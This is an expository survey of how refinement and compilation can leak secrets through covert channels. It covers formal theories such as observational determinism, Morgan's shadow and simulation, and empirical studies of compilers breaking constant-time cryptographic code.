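John Meacham won with a 55-line program for an image format that stores brightness values as ordinary decimal numbers. The program replaces each digit in the area to be blacked out with a zero, so 7 becomes 0, 64 becomes 00 and 255 becomes 000. All three display as black, but the number of zeros shows roughly how bright the original was. For a scanned page of pure black text on a white background, this would be enough to recover every letter.

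Whether a detail is an open choice or an unmodelled observation depends on how much the specification records. The number of zeros is an open choice if the specification describes the file. If it describes only the picture, the number is an unmodelled observation, because the picture looks the same however many zeros the file contains.

The contest's popularity shows that many programmers can write such programs, but not that the programs are common in practice, because the organizers asked entrants to cheat and required no proofs. Craver says that working out what the entries were doing "wasn't easy", even though the judges knew each one was supposed to contain a trick.

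There is also some reason to expect these traps to be rare. Covert channels pass information in violation of a system's security policy. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) excludes those that only administrators could exploit, because administrators usually have more effective ways to disclose secrets. Many dishonest developers also have more effective ways, though proofs and code reviews may block some of the easier ones.

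### How many bits open choices can carry

The observer can learn only a limited amount from the open choices, however the planner settles them. Let N be the number of completions the observer can tell apart, and let p be the observer's chance of guessing the secret correctly before seeing the completion. The observer would guess the most likely secret, so no secret has a probability above p.

After seeing the completion, the observer guesses whichever secret is now most likely. For any one of the N possible observations, the probability that it occurs and that the resulting guess is right can't exceed the probability of the guessed secret, which is at most p. Adding these probabilities over all N observations gives

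P(correct guess afterwards) ≤ N · p

The chance of a correct guess therefore grows by a factor of at most N, which corresponds to a leak of at most log₂ N bits. One list from the login manager can raise the chance of guessing the password from 1 in 1,048,576 to at most 1 in 524,288, and twenty lists can raise it to certainty.

If a plan contains k independent choices with n distinguishable options each, there are nᵏ completions, so the limit is

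log₂(nᵏ) = k · log₂ n

| Open choice | Distinguishable completions | Limit in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending or reversed list, one call | 2 | 1 |
| Ascending or reversed list, 20 calls | 2²⁰ | 20 |
| Order of eight suppliers | 40,320 | 15.3 |
| Order of ten accounts | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| One of four wordings in each of 100 messages | 4¹⁰⁰ | 200 |

The formula for independent choices would give 8 · log₂ 8 = 24 bits for the eight suppliers. The true limit is lower because the assistant can't pick a supplier it has already contacted. Each choice in the last row looks trivial, but together they could carry more than a 128-bit encryption key.

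*Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) shows that, for programs that turn a secret input into a visible output, the same limit holds if we measure leakage as an average number of bits. A program reaches the limit when the secret fully determines the output and every output is equally likely. Lowe (2004) also defines the capacity of a covert channel by counting how many behaviours an outsider can distinguish in a user who has secrets.

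*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends the result to deterministic systems that the observer can query repeatedly. The relevant number is the largest number of outputs possible under any single strategy for choosing queries. In the login manager, the developer's guesses are part of the strategy, so they don't add to the count. However the developer chooses them, 20 calls can produce at most 2²⁰ different series of lists.

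Actual leakage can be far below the limit. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) considers an ordinary password check, which reveals only whether an attempt was right. Its limit is one bit because it has two possible answers, but for a random 64-bit password it leaks only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost always no. The malicious login manager also gives one of two answers, but it leaks a full bit per call because the developer can choose guesses that make both equally likely. Leakage also depends on the implementer. *Formal approaches to information hiding* describes a specification that one program meets by revealing only whether a secret number is odd or even, and another meets by revealing the number itself.

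Mestel proves that as the number of steps increases, the capacity of a deterministic system with finitely many states grows either in proportion to that number or no faster than its logarithm. For example, in one scheduler a user can take over a shared resource once, and can send information only by choosing when to start and stop. Over 1,000 steps, this allows about half a million combinations of start and stop times, or about 19 bits. A system that relays one bit at each step could carry 1,000 bits in the same time. Mestel regards the faster kind of growth as dangerous and the slower kind as broadly safe, but not in every situation. A 19-bit leak would almost be enough to reveal the password in the login example.

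All these limits assume the worst about whoever settles the open choices. Mestel calls a choice "demonic" if someone who knows the secret can use the choice to send information, and "innocent" if it depends only on earlier events and not on the secret. Innocent choices may leak much less than the limit, but Mestel left open how to calculate their capacity.

The limit can also be too low if the person counting overlooks something the observer can see. The repaired login manager can't leak the password through its results, because only one list is permitted for each set of accounts. But if the observer has a clock and can distinguish two delays, the limit rises to one bit per call. With ten distinguishable delays, it would be 3.3 bits per call, and seven calls could reveal the whole password.

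## Proved conditions under which secrecy survives refinement

The proofs for the malicious login manager contain no errors, so more careful proofs of the same kind wouldn't have stopped it. To protect the password, a designer has to change either the specification, by demanding more or leaving less open, or the test that decides which programs count as refinements. Researchers have proved theorems for both approaches, but each theorem has a limitation, such as ruling out harmless implementations or covering only some kinds of leak.

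The two-supplier plan is a convenient test case. A good remedy should accept the assistant that always starts with A and reject the one that starts with A when the bit is 0 and B when it is 1.

### Leaving the implementer no visible choices

The simplest remedy is to specify everything the observer can see. Roscoe, Woodcock and Wulf showed how refinement can preserve noninterference in deterministic systems, as Heisel, Pfitzmann and Santen note in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement*. If public information already determines what the observer sees, a refinement has no alternatives to remove. The plan would have to specify "ask A, then B", and an assistant that sometimes started with B would no longer refine it.

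*Observational Determinism for Concurrent Program Security* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2003) describes a programming language with observational determinism built in. A program in this language can have any number of threads, or parts that run side by side. A scheduler decides which thread goes next, so an attacker who can predict the scheduler might learn a secret from the order in which the threads act. Programs resist such attacks if they obey the language's type system, a set of rules checked before a program runs.

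The paper's abstract describes the property as strong, but in the supplier case it is less restrictive than that suggests, because the order may still depend on anything public. For example, the rule "alphabetical order, but leave suppliers that are closed today until last" satisfies it. Choosing the order by coin toss would violate the property despite being harmless, just as the stream cipher failed Roscoe's test.

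A team that wants this guarantee can leave the order open in the first version of its plan, choose one later and prove observational determinism then. Any further refinement will keep the property. But the team won't have a proof of secrecy before building starts.

The proof also has to account for the order of updates to public variables. Early versions of the definition compared each variable's history separately, and later researchers found that this missed leaks through that order. In the supplier case, A and B each have a record of one request, whichever the assistant contacts first. Comparing A's records with each other, and then B's, would therefore show no difference between a bit of 0 and a bit of 1.

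Determinism also rules out probabilistic leaks. If all runs that start from the same public state look the same, no observation can be likelier under one secret than under another. *Probabilistic Noninterference Based on Program Dependence Graphs* (Giffhorn and Snelting, 2012) uses observational determinism in an algorithm that checks concurrent programs for such leaks.

Engineers can also refine deterministic systems by dividing a component into smaller ones. In *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, van der Meyden (2012) starts from a design that lists the components and the permitted information flows between them. The more detailed design may allow a flow between two parts only if the original allowed it between the components they belong to. For example, if the finance office may not send information to suppliers, neither may any team within it. Van der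 Meyden proves, for five definitions of security, that any system complying with the detailed design also complies with the original.

This result guarantees only as much secrecy as the chosen definition of security requires. Under one of the five definitions, a trusted go-between may forward an email attachment from a secret component to a public one without opening it, and so pass on information it has not inspected.

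### Choices by someone who doesn't know the secret

Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013) show in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers (Part II)* that a secret can leak even when the scheduler choosing the order of actions can't see it.

Van der Meyden and Zhang study systems with an insider who has secrets, an outsider who shouldn't learn them, and a scheduler that determines who acts next. The scheduler's choices may depend on when the insider acted, but not on what the insider did. Refining the scheduler removes some of its options, and the refined scheduler must obey the same restriction. They examined five definitions of secrecy based on comparing runs, and only two survive every such refinement.

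In one of their counterexamples, the insider performs one of two secret actions, h or h′, and the system performs one internal step, in either order. The outsider then sees a 0 or a 1. If the insider went first, a 1 means h′, but if the system went first, a 1 means h. The order therefore works like an encryption key, and an outsider who doesn't know it can't interpret the 1. Now suppose an engineer refines the scheduler so that the insider always goes first. The new scheduler still has no information about the secret action, but the outsider can now tell that a 1 means h′.

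The two definitions that survive refinement require secrecy even if the outsider finds out the exact schedule. One assumes that the insider is innocent, and the other that the insider is trying to send a message. The proof relies on the fact that, in a system secure under either definition, every run has a partner with different secret actions but the same schedule and the same appearance to the outsider. A blind scheduler can't tell the two apart, so it can't remove one and keep the other. The leaking version of the two-supplier plan did this when it removed 0BA and kept 1BA.

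A clerk who doesn't know the reserve price could therefore put the suppliers in any order, and even publish the list in advance. The theorem doesn't cover the assistant, which knows the price when it chooses. The theorem also covers only refinements of the scheduler. In another example, a hidden choice inside the system determines what the outsider's 1 means, and an engineer who removes one of the options for that choice reveals the secret action.

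Van der Meyden and Zhang also prove that if a system leaks under a blind scheduler, by any of the five definitions, it also leaks under some blind scheduler that has no open choices left. Checking all the blind schedulers with no open choices is therefore enough to tell whether the system leaks under any blind scheduler.

### Choices fixed before the program starts

In *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong consider programs that exchange messages with their users while running. They protect a user's strategy, the rule the user follows to pick each input based on earlier messages. Protecting only the inputs would be too weak. For example, the disloyal sender who exploits the stream cipher never enters the secret into the system, and the secret only affects how the sender responds to each stream bit.

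O'Neill and colleagues represent the open choices with lists of zeros and ones fixed before the program starts. At each open choice, the program takes the next entry, where 0 means the first option and 1 means the second. A program satisfies "noninterference under refinement" if, for every possible set of lists, the outsider's possible observations are the same whatever strategy the insider follows.

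Public and secret choices need separate lists. For example, suppose a program reads a secret bit and, if the bit is 0, makes a secret choice between two instructions that do nothing. In either case, it then makes a public choice between printing 0 and printing 1. If both choices use a single list that begins 1, 0, then when the secret bit is 0, the secret choice uses the 1 and the program prints 0. When the bit is 1, the program skips the secret choice and prints 1. The output equals the secret bit, although neither choice refers to it.

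O'Neill and colleagues state that the definition can't represent choices that depend on what happens during the run, such as the current value of a variable, because the lists exist in advance. They leave such choices to future work. The supplier plan would pass, since for any order fixed in advance the suppliers see the same thing at every price. But the assistant in the example learns the price before choosing the order, which the definition doesn't cover. The proof is therefore useful to a manager who can make sure that someone settles the order before the assistant learns the price.

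They also provide a type system and prove that every program it accepts satisfies their definitions. The type system rejects some secure programs too, because no automatic checker can accept exactly the secure ones. Such a checker could also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For example, the type system rejects every loop whose condition depends on a secret, because a loop that never ends would hold back any later public message. It rejects these loops even when they always end and do no harm.

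### Random choices

A specification can also require a random choice, such as a coin toss, and in McIver and Morgan's model an implementer can't remove that randomness. Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, applies this to a guessing attack. The program picks a secret bit by an open choice and then guesses it by tossing a coin. An implementer can fix the secret at 0 but can't replace the toss with an instruction that copies the secret.

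The resulting guarantees are probabilities. Cock illustrates this with the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the prize, and the contestant may switch to the remaining door. The first guess is random, while the position of the prize and the host's door are open choices. Cock proves that a contestant who switches wins with probability at least 2/3, however an implementer settles the open choices. If the first guess were an open choice too, an implementer could make it right every time, and a contestant who switched would always lose.

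Without the coin, unequal probabilities could leak the bit, as they did in the 60/40 version of the login manager. Requiring only that both orders remain possible at both values of the bit would be simpler and would ensure generalized noninterference, but it would not prevent this leak.

Suppose the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the assistant picks the order that matches the bit (A first for 0, B first for 1) 99% of the time. The runs 0AB and 1BA then each have a probability of 49.5%, and 0BA and 1AB each have 0.5%. All four runs of the approved plan are still possible, but an observer who sees A go first can guess that the bit is 0 and be right 99% of the time.

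Before seeing the order, the observer lacks one bit of information. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.99 · log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 · log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

so the order reveals about 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. The assistant that always follows the secret reveals one full bit, so keeping the two improbable runs prevents only about 8% of the leak.

O'Neill and colleagues give a program with the same probabilities, which prints a bit that usually shows whether a secret number is odd or even. The program satisfies noninterference under refinement if one treats its random choices as open ones. They therefore add a stricter condition, probabilistic noninterference, which requires each public sequence of messages to have the same probability whatever strategy the insider follows. A fair coin meets this condition, and so does a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, provided the assistant uses the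 same coin at both values of the bit.

The drawback of a random order is that nobody can choose a convenient one. Random ordering is also hard to audit. The log of a single purchase looks the same whether the assistant tossed a coin once or kept tossing until it got the order it wanted, and even many logs would provide only statistical evidence.

### Morgan's shadow

In *The Shadow Knows*, Morgan lets the specification leave choices open and changes what counts as a refinement. A program has a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Morgan adds the shadow, H, the set of values that h could still have, given everything the observer has seen. If H is {0, 1}, the observer can't tell which value h has, but if H is {1}, the observer knows that h is 1.

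Each instruction updates the shadow H. When the program sets v, H shrinks to the values of h that fit what the observer now sees. When the program secretly chooses a new value for h, H becomes the set of all values the choice allowed.

An implementation refines a specification if, for every result (v, h, H₁) the implementation can produce, the specification can produce a result (v, h, H₂) with H₂ ⊆ H₁. An implementer may therefore leave the observer more ignorant than the specification does, but never less.

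Suppose that h is 1 and that the observer doesn't know this, so H starts as {0, 1}.

| Program | Possible results (v, h, H) |
|---|---|
| Choose v from {0, 1} | (0, 1, {0, 1}) and (1, 1, {0, 1}) |
| Set v to 0 | (0, 1, {0, 1}) |
| Set v to h | (1, 1, {1}) |

"Set v to 0" refines "choose v from {0, 1}" because its only result is also a result of the specification. "Set v to h" does not refine it, because when h is 1 the result has v = 1 and the shadow {1}. The specification would need a result with v = 1 and a shadow no larger than {1}, but it always leaves the shadow at {0, 1}. If v stands for the supplier that the assistant contacts first, the assistant that always starts with A passes Morgan's test and the one that follows the bit fails it, as they should.

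Morgan (2009) explains in *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* that the two results must agree on h, even though the observer can't see it, because later code might copy h into v. If refinement ignored h, "choose h from {0, 1}" would refine "set h to 0", since it leaves the observer more ignorant. But if "set v to h" were added to both, only the supposed refinement could show a 1 in v.

### Why overwriting doesn't restore secrecy

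Suppose a program sets v to h and then sets v to 0. Someone who sees only the final value of v learns nothing about h, but under Morgan's semantics h still counts as revealed, because the first instruction shrinks the shadow to {h} and setting a visible variable can never enlarge it.

Morgan argues that any practical theory of refinement has to treat the program this way. Morgan adds a third instruction, "choose v from {0, 1}". It overwrites the result of the second instruction, so an engineer may delete the second, leaving "set v to h; choose v from {0, 1}". The engineer may then refine the remaining choice to "leave v as it is", since that is one of the permitted results. The program is now "set v to h", which reveals the secret. Each step was an ordinary simplification that didn't involve h, so the program must have been insecure from the start.

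Morgan (2007), in a longer version of *The Shadow Knows*, uses a similar argument to show that the observer must also be able to see which branch a program takes. Otherwise, each small change would first require searching the whole program for hidden variables, which Morgan considers impractical. The 2009 paper compares the observer to an attacker running the program in a debugger, who can pause between instructions and see the current line and the visible variables, but not the hidden ones.

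These assumptions would have exposed the leak in the repaired login manager, because either the encoded password in its output variable or the branches behind its different delays would have shrunk the shadow. The approach doesn't model time, so it would miss a single instruction whose running time depended on the password.

Assuming a strong observer also has a drawback. A program that tests the secret and then does nothing in either case counts as revealing it, although many real observers would notice no difference.

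Morgan's version also protects the final value of h, not its initial value. A program that displays h and then replaces it with a new hidden value counts as secure, because the observer doesn't know the new value. Someone who wants to protect the original reserve price must therefore leave h unchanged and let the program work on a hidden copy.

### The Dining Cryptographers

Forbidding all refinements would also preserve every secret. To show that the shadow doesn't restrict engineers too much, Morgan derives a known protocol, the Dining Cryptographers, from a short specification.

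Three cryptographers, Ada, Ben and Cleo, learn from their waiter that someone has already paid for dinner. Either one of them paid or the US National Security Agency did. They want to find out which, without revealing the payer if it was one of them. Each pair tosses a coin that the third person can't see. Each cryptographer then has three bits: the two coins they can see, and a 1 if they paid or a 0 if they didn't. Each announces 1 if an odd number of their bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

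Suppose the coin between Ada and Ben shows 1, the coin between Ben and Cleo shows 1, the coin between Ada and Cleo shows 0, and Ben paid. Ada, Ben and Cleo each announce 1. The number of ones is odd, so one of them paid. If none of them had paid, Ben would have announced 0 and the number would have been even. This works because each coin affects two announcements and so cancels out.

Morgan begins with a single instruction that announces whether one of the three cryptographers paid. He takes the viewpoint of one cryptographer, who sees two of the three coins. The main step adds the third coin as a hidden key and publishes another cryptographer's answer in encrypted form. Morgan proves that such a message reveals nothing if each possible message could have come from every possible secret, given some key. The remaining steps rearrange the instructions until they match the protocol. Each step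 leaves the observer at least as ignorant as before, so the finished protocol needs no separate proof of secrecy.

The specification reveals whether one of the three cryptographers paid, so it is not perfectly secret. Morgan's theorem guarantees only that the protocol reveals no more than that, which is all the cryptographers want.

Morgan's test also rejects a faulty variant that ordinary refinement accepts, in which each cryptographer adds one coin and subtracts the other instead of counting ones. The coins still cancel, and the total is odd exactly when one of the cryptographers paid. But Ben would announce the coin he shares with Ada, minus the coin he shares with Cleo, plus 1 for paying. If the first coin shows 1 and the second shows 0, he announces 2, which is possible only for someone who paid.

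The shadow records which values are possible, but not how likely they are. If a coin landed on 0 in 99% of tosses, the shadow would still be {0, 1}, but an answer encrypted with that coin would match the true answer 99% of the time. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, this would leak about 0.92 bits, the same as before. Morgan planned to add probability later, and this version also leaves out loops and programs that run side by side.

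### Keeping the runs that protect the secret

Another approach controls which runs an implementer removes. Mantel defined refinement operators that do this and proved that they preserve certain information flow properties. Heisel and colleagues describe the operators as modifying a designer's intended refinement until it preserves the property.

Suppose a designer removes 0BA from the two-supplier plan. A repair could restore secrecy by putting 0BA back or by also removing 1BA, which would make the assistant always start with A. The designer asked for neither result. In the eight-supplier plan, a designer who ruled out one order at one price might have to rule it out at all 40,320 prices. Heisel and colleagues object that such changes are hard to predict and that the result may be hard to implement.

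Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, let the designer name the facts that should stay secret. An implementation preserves secrecy if, for each of its runs, the specification has a run that looks the same to the observer and reveals at least as much about those facts. An implementation may therefore reveal something that the specification already reveals.

Secrecy provably survives refinement if two conditions hold. First, as in ordinary refinement, every visible trace of the implementation must also be a trace of the specification. Second, the implementation must simulate the specification, which means that it can match every step the specification could take, and that the same secret facts hold after each matched step. If the observer can't rule out a fact in the specification, the fact is true in some run of the specification. The simulation guarantees a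 matching run in the implementation, so the observer can't rule out the fact there either.

The assistant that follows the bit fails the second condition because it can't match the run 0BA. But the harmless assistant that always starts with A also fails it, because it can't match any run that starts with B. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Together, the two conditions force the specification and the implementation to have the same visible traces, so they don't help an implementer who wants to settle a visible choice.

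These conditions do help someone who wants to change how a program works internally. Alur and colleagues use Battleship as an example, a game in which a player must say whether a given square holds part of a ship. One program stores the board as a full grid. The other stores a list of the occupied squares in each row, and answers "no" immediately if that list is empty. The simulation proves that both programs keep the same secrets from an opponent who sees only the answers. An opponent who can count the second program's internal steps learns more, because a "no" takes four steps if the whole row is empty and five if it isn't.

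Existing tools can check for a simulation, which also gives this method a practical advantage over checking secrecy directly. Alur and colleagues prove that the logics used by standard model checkers, which are programs that test designs automatically, can't express their general notion of secrecy.

Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, find a similar limit based on a requirement's logical form. Refinement preserves requirements that only compare runs, such as observational determinism. For requirements of the form "for all runs there exists a run", such as generalized noninterference, they can guarantee preservation in general only if the two systems are equivalent, so that no run has disappeared. A particular refinement may still be safe, as the assistant that always starts with A shows, but someone has to prove it separately.

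A proof of secrecy for one system may not carry over to an equivalent system described in different terms. Lamport and Schneider give the example of a screen described either by its characters or by its pixels. A proof that the characters reveal nothing doesn't rule out a leak through the exact shade of a pixel. To carry secrecy over from characters to pixels, an engineer has to prove several further conditions. One is, roughly, that whenever the original proof supplies a run with matching characters, the corresponding pixels match in the way pixel-level secrecy requires.

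### Specifying what an observer may learn

Heisel and colleagues give each description a "window", a channel that carries everything an outsider can observe. The specification's window shows what the outsider is allowed to see, while the implementation's window shows what the designer can't hide. The latter may include details that aren't in the specification, such as encrypted messages.

This approach separates two reasons for leaving a choice open, a distinction that Heisel and colleagues credit to Jürjens. Some choices are open because the designer hasn't decided yet, and a refinement may settle them. Others are open to protect a secret, and a refinement must preserve them. Ordinary specifications use the same notation for both.

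Suppose the specification lets an outsider see the length of each message but nothing else. The words "accept" and "reject" both have six letters, so the outsider must not be able to tell them apart. An implementation may encrypt them, but anything the outsider might see must be equally likely for both words, however someone settles the remaining open choices. An implementation that produced a certain encrypted text 60% of the time for "accept" and 40% of the time for "reject" would fail, even though either word could have produced that text. The condition therefore rules out the assistant that follows the bit 99% of the time.

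A refinement that is safe for one component can leak secrets when engineers combine that component with another. Santen, Heisel and Pfitzmann, in *Confidentiality-Preserving Refinement is Compositional — Sometimes*, describe a secure message service connected to a second component, whose window displays whatever arrives on one of its channels. In the specification, the service sends only zeros on this channel, but the implementation encrypts its messages and sends the key there. The change is safe for the service alone, since its own window doesn't show the key. But the second component displays the key, so an outsider who sees both windows can read every message. Santen and colleagues state the exact condition under which a refinement of one component stays safe in the whole system, and engineers have to check it for each combination.

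*On Compositional Information Flow Aware Refinement* (2021) continues in this direction, requiring that no refinement step let an observer learn anything the abstract model doesn't already reveal. It allows for new side channels, such as timing, and for the deliberate release of some secrets. *A Case Study in Information Flow Refinement for Low Level Systems* (Guanciale, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) applies the same method to a separation kernel, a small program that keeps other programs on a computer apart.

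The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What the implementer may still choose | What stays unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational determinism (Zdancewic and Myers) | Everything the observer sees after a given public start | Internal details, and any visible rule based on public information | Observations that the description omits |
| Blind schedulers (van der Meyden and Zhang) | The scheduler's ignorance of secret actions, and secrecy even if the schedule is known | Any schedule that ignores those actions | Changes to the system itself |
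| Choices fixed in advance (O'Neill and colleagues) | Separate lists of public and secret choices | The contents of the lists | Choices made during the run by someone who knows the secret |
| Random choice (Cock) | The probabilities | Any choices that the specification leaves open | Secrets known to someone who can see or repeat the toss |
| Shadow (Morgan) | The least that the observer must remain ignorant of | Visible choices that don't shrink the shadow | Unequal probabilities, and the timing of single instructions |
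| Refinement operators (Mantel) | A particular information flow property | A proposed refinement, which the operator may change | Unequal probabilities |
| Simulation (Alur and colleagues) | All visible traces | Data formats and internal steps | Unequal probabilities, and observations that the description omits |
| Equivalence (Lamport and Schneider) | The whole set of runs | Nothing that the description records | Details that appear only in a more concrete description |
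| Windows (Heisel and colleagues) | What the observer may learn, including probabilities | Data formats and encryption | Leaks through other components |

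## Secrecy lost and kept in real software

Most of the leaks described so far are invented examples. Compilers, which translate source code into processor instructions, cause real leaks unintentionally while working as designed.

*TRUST THE MATH, FEAR THE COMPILER* (Meusel, 2026) describes a website that compares a typed password with the stored one character by character and stops at the first mismatch. The site takes 1 millisecond to reject the guesses "a" to "e", but 2 milliseconds to reject "f". So the password must start with "f", and the attacker goes on to try "fa", "fb" and so on. For a password of eight lower-case letters and digits, this takes at most 8 × 36 = 288 guesses, whereas trying every combination could take 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion.

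Programmers prevent such attacks with constant-time programming, which means writing code whose branches and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. Meusel's safer version goes through every letter and keeps track of whether any of them differed. But GCC 15.2, a version of one of the most widely used compilers, put the early exit back. Once one letter is wrong, the answer has to be no, so skipping the rest saves time. (The code wasn't a perfect precaution, since it used an operator that lets a program skip a single comparison after a mismatch. But nothing in it told the program to leave the loop.)

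GCC followed the rules of C++, the language used in the example. Those rules cover a program's results but not its running time, and both versions give the same answer for every pair of passwords. The running time is an unmodelled observation, like the delays in the repaired login manager.

GCC had also finished compiling before anyone typed a password. Hiding a secret from the scheduler sometimes protects it, but it didn't here. GCC generated code that stops at the first mismatch, which makes the running program's behavior depend on the secret. A manager could make the same mistake with the supplier plan. Even without knowing the reserve price, the manager could write the rule "start with the suppliers whose past quotes came closest to the reserve price", and the order would then depend on that price.

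Meusel, who co-maintains the cryptographic library Botan, repairs the code by disguising its truth values from the compiler. Replacing true and false with 32-bit numbers produced acceptable machine code, but GCC's analysis still treated the numbers as truth values. The final version passes each number through empty assembly code, which the compiler can't analyse. This works, but Meusel calls the result "a mess" and asks how anyone is supposed to maintain it.

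### How often compilers cause leaks

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) tested eight cryptographic libraries on six types of processor, using many versions and settings of the GCC and LLVM compilers. They ran each program with different secret keys, kept everything else the same, and looked for differences in the branches it took and the memory addresses it used. Of the 5,716 programs that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one memory access that did. The total of 13,341 issues includes many repeats, such as one fault in Botan that appeared over 100 times in every test on one type of processor.

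The leaks turned up in five of the eight libraries. One of the five was HACL\*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code was free of them.

Many of the leaks began with a standard trick for choosing between two values without a branch. The program builds a mask, a number whose binary digits are all 1 or all 0, depending on the secret. It takes each digit of the result from the first value where the mask has a 1, and from the second value where the mask has a 0. If the values are 0110 and 1001, a mask of 1111 gives 0110 and a mask of 0000 gives 1001. The program always reads both values, so its branches and memory accesses don't depend on the secret, unless the compiler replaces the arithmetic with something faster.

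| Library | What the source code does | What the machine code does |
|---|---|---|
| HACL\* | Reads two values and uses a mask to keep one | Reads only the chosen value (LLVM, on 32-bit ARM and MIPS) |
| Botan | Always adds the carry in a long addition, even if it is 0 | Skips the addition if the carry is 0 (GCC, on MIPS and 32-bit x86) |
| BearSSL | Compares every byte of a key with a limit, using only arithmetic | Branches on the result (LLVM, on RISC-V) |
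| BoringSSL | Tests several conditions together | Tests them separately, so the path shows which one failed (LLVM, on three processor types) |

Schneider and colleagues included old compilers, unusual settings and less common processors, so the 7.5% is not an estimate of how much deployed software leaks. They found fewer problems on the processor types used in most laptops and phones, and they didn't check whether an attacker could exploit each leak. But they compared only eight runs of each program, so they probably missed some leaks. Newer compilers tended to do worse, presumably because they optimise more aggressively. Turning optimisation off reduced the number of leaks, but some remained, including the fault in Botan's addition.

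*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, by Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, reports much higher figures. The study used six compilers and found violations in 93 of 127 algorithms and in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases (14%). But these totals include leaks that were already in the source code, such as encryption routines that look up a secret-dependent position in a table. In some cases the compiler removed a leak that the programmer had left in. Schneider and colleagues tried to filter out faults in the source, so their figures are a better guide to the leaks that compilers add.

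In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced several leaks to particular compiler optimisations. BearSSL's code for RSA, a common encryption method, reads every entry of a table and uses masks to keep the one it needs, so that an observer can't tell which one. LLVM 18 first replaces the masks with an instruction called "select", which picks one of two values. This is still safe, because many processors can carry out a select without branching. But a later optimisation moves the choice outside the loop that copies an entry, so the program copies only the entry it needs.

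When Geimer and Maurice switched off that optimisation, a second one introduced a branch, and when they switched off the second, a third did the same. The code was safe only with all three off. In another part of BearSSL, one optimisation happened to undo the damage caused by another. A programmer reading the source could hardly have predicted either outcome.

In these tests, switching off three kinds of optimisation in each compiler removed every leak the compilers had added to constant-time code. With LLVM, this slowed BearSSL by 3.3% on average and a second library, MbedTLS, by less than 1%. The speeds varied so much between operations that Geimer and Maurice consider the slowdown negligible. They warn that other optimisations may cause leaks that their tests didn't reveal.

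In *CT-LLVM*, Zhang and Barthe are less optimistic about compiler settings. They found that every kind of LLVM leak that Schneider and colleagues reported passes through the select instruction. They argue that only removing every select would prevent the leaks, because a later version of LLVM could turn any that remain into branches. They also found that some repairs to leaking code had created new leaks.

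Specialised software has the same problem. RustSec's *Non-constant-time code generation on ARM32 targets* (2026) describes a fault in cmov, a small library for choosing between two values without revealing which was chosen. The library included a hint meant to keep the optimiser from changing the code, but LLVM still inserted a branch when compiling for 32-bit ARM processors. One update strengthened this protection, and the next replaced the function that builds the selection mask with hand-written assembly.

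### Stating the requirement or checking the result

Programmers use such disguises because C gives them no way to specify that a calculation must not branch on a secret. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) proposes adding one. Programmers would write a special "constant-time select", which LLVM would have to keep unchanged until its last stage, then translate into instructions that don't branch. In early tests, the select stayed constant-time at every optimisation level. A similar proposal from 2018 never became part of LLVM. According to LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection* (2026), the new one was still going through automated tests on 22 May 2026.

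The alternative is to check the machine code itself, because checks on source code are useful only under strong assumptions about the compiler (*FreeSBee*, 2026). Botan's developers run nightly tests with Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program's behaviour depends on memory that was never filled in. They mark the secrets as unfilled memory, so Valgrind reports any branch that depends on them. Like other methods that test a program by running it, this covers only the code that the tests use.

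An inspection of machine code also applies only to that machine code. *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), which tests an encryption scheme on small processors, counts the compiler's version and settings as part of what was audited. Changing either means repeating the audit, even if the source code stays the same.

### Compilers with a proof of secrecy

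A proof could cover every program a compiler translates, but someone must first decide what the observer sees. The usual choice is a record of every branch the program takes and every memory address it uses. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same record, whatever the secrets are. This is observational determinism for an observer who sees more than usual.

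Refinement preserves observational determinism, but that result assumes both systems are described in the same terms. A compiler changes the terms, because the machine code has different branches and addresses from the source. The proof therefore has to show, for each stage, that two runs with matching records before the stage still have matching records after it. The LLVM stage that stopped copying unneeded table entries would fail this test, because two different secrets produce the same record before it and different records after it.

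Geimer and Maurice report that researchers have completed such a proof for an extended version of CompCert, a C compiler that already had a formal proof of correctness. Few developers use secure compilers of this kind, because they support fewer processors than GCC and LLVM and perform worse. Rewriting a library in a language designed for cryptography is another option, but it takes a lot of work.

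A program can meet the usual definition of constant-time and still leak secrets in two ways that the record leaves out. First, some processors take longer to divide certain numbers than others, so a secret can affect the running time without affecting any branch or address. Second, processors use speculative execution, in which they guess which way a branch will go and start on the next instructions before they know. Gerlach and colleagues explain that an attacker can manipulate these guesses so that the processor briefly runs code the program would never normally reach. If that code uses a secret as a memory address, the attacker may be able to recover the secret.

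### Operating systems that keep programs apart

An operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware, constantly makes choices that other programs can observe, such as which program runs next. A separation kernel divides programs into isolated groups called partitions and allows information to pass between them only along approved routes. If it always ran the most urgent task first, a partition with a secret could signal to another by keeping the processor busy.

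The developers of seL4, a small kernel with a formal proof of correctness, removed this choice in the version they used for separation. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) describes how the partitions take turns of fixed length in a fixed order. The kernel still uses priorities to choose between tasks within a partition. This schedule can waste time. If a partition with a 10-millisecond turn finishes its work after 3 milliseconds, the kernel can't give the other 7 to a busier partition, because that partition could then detect that the first had finished early.

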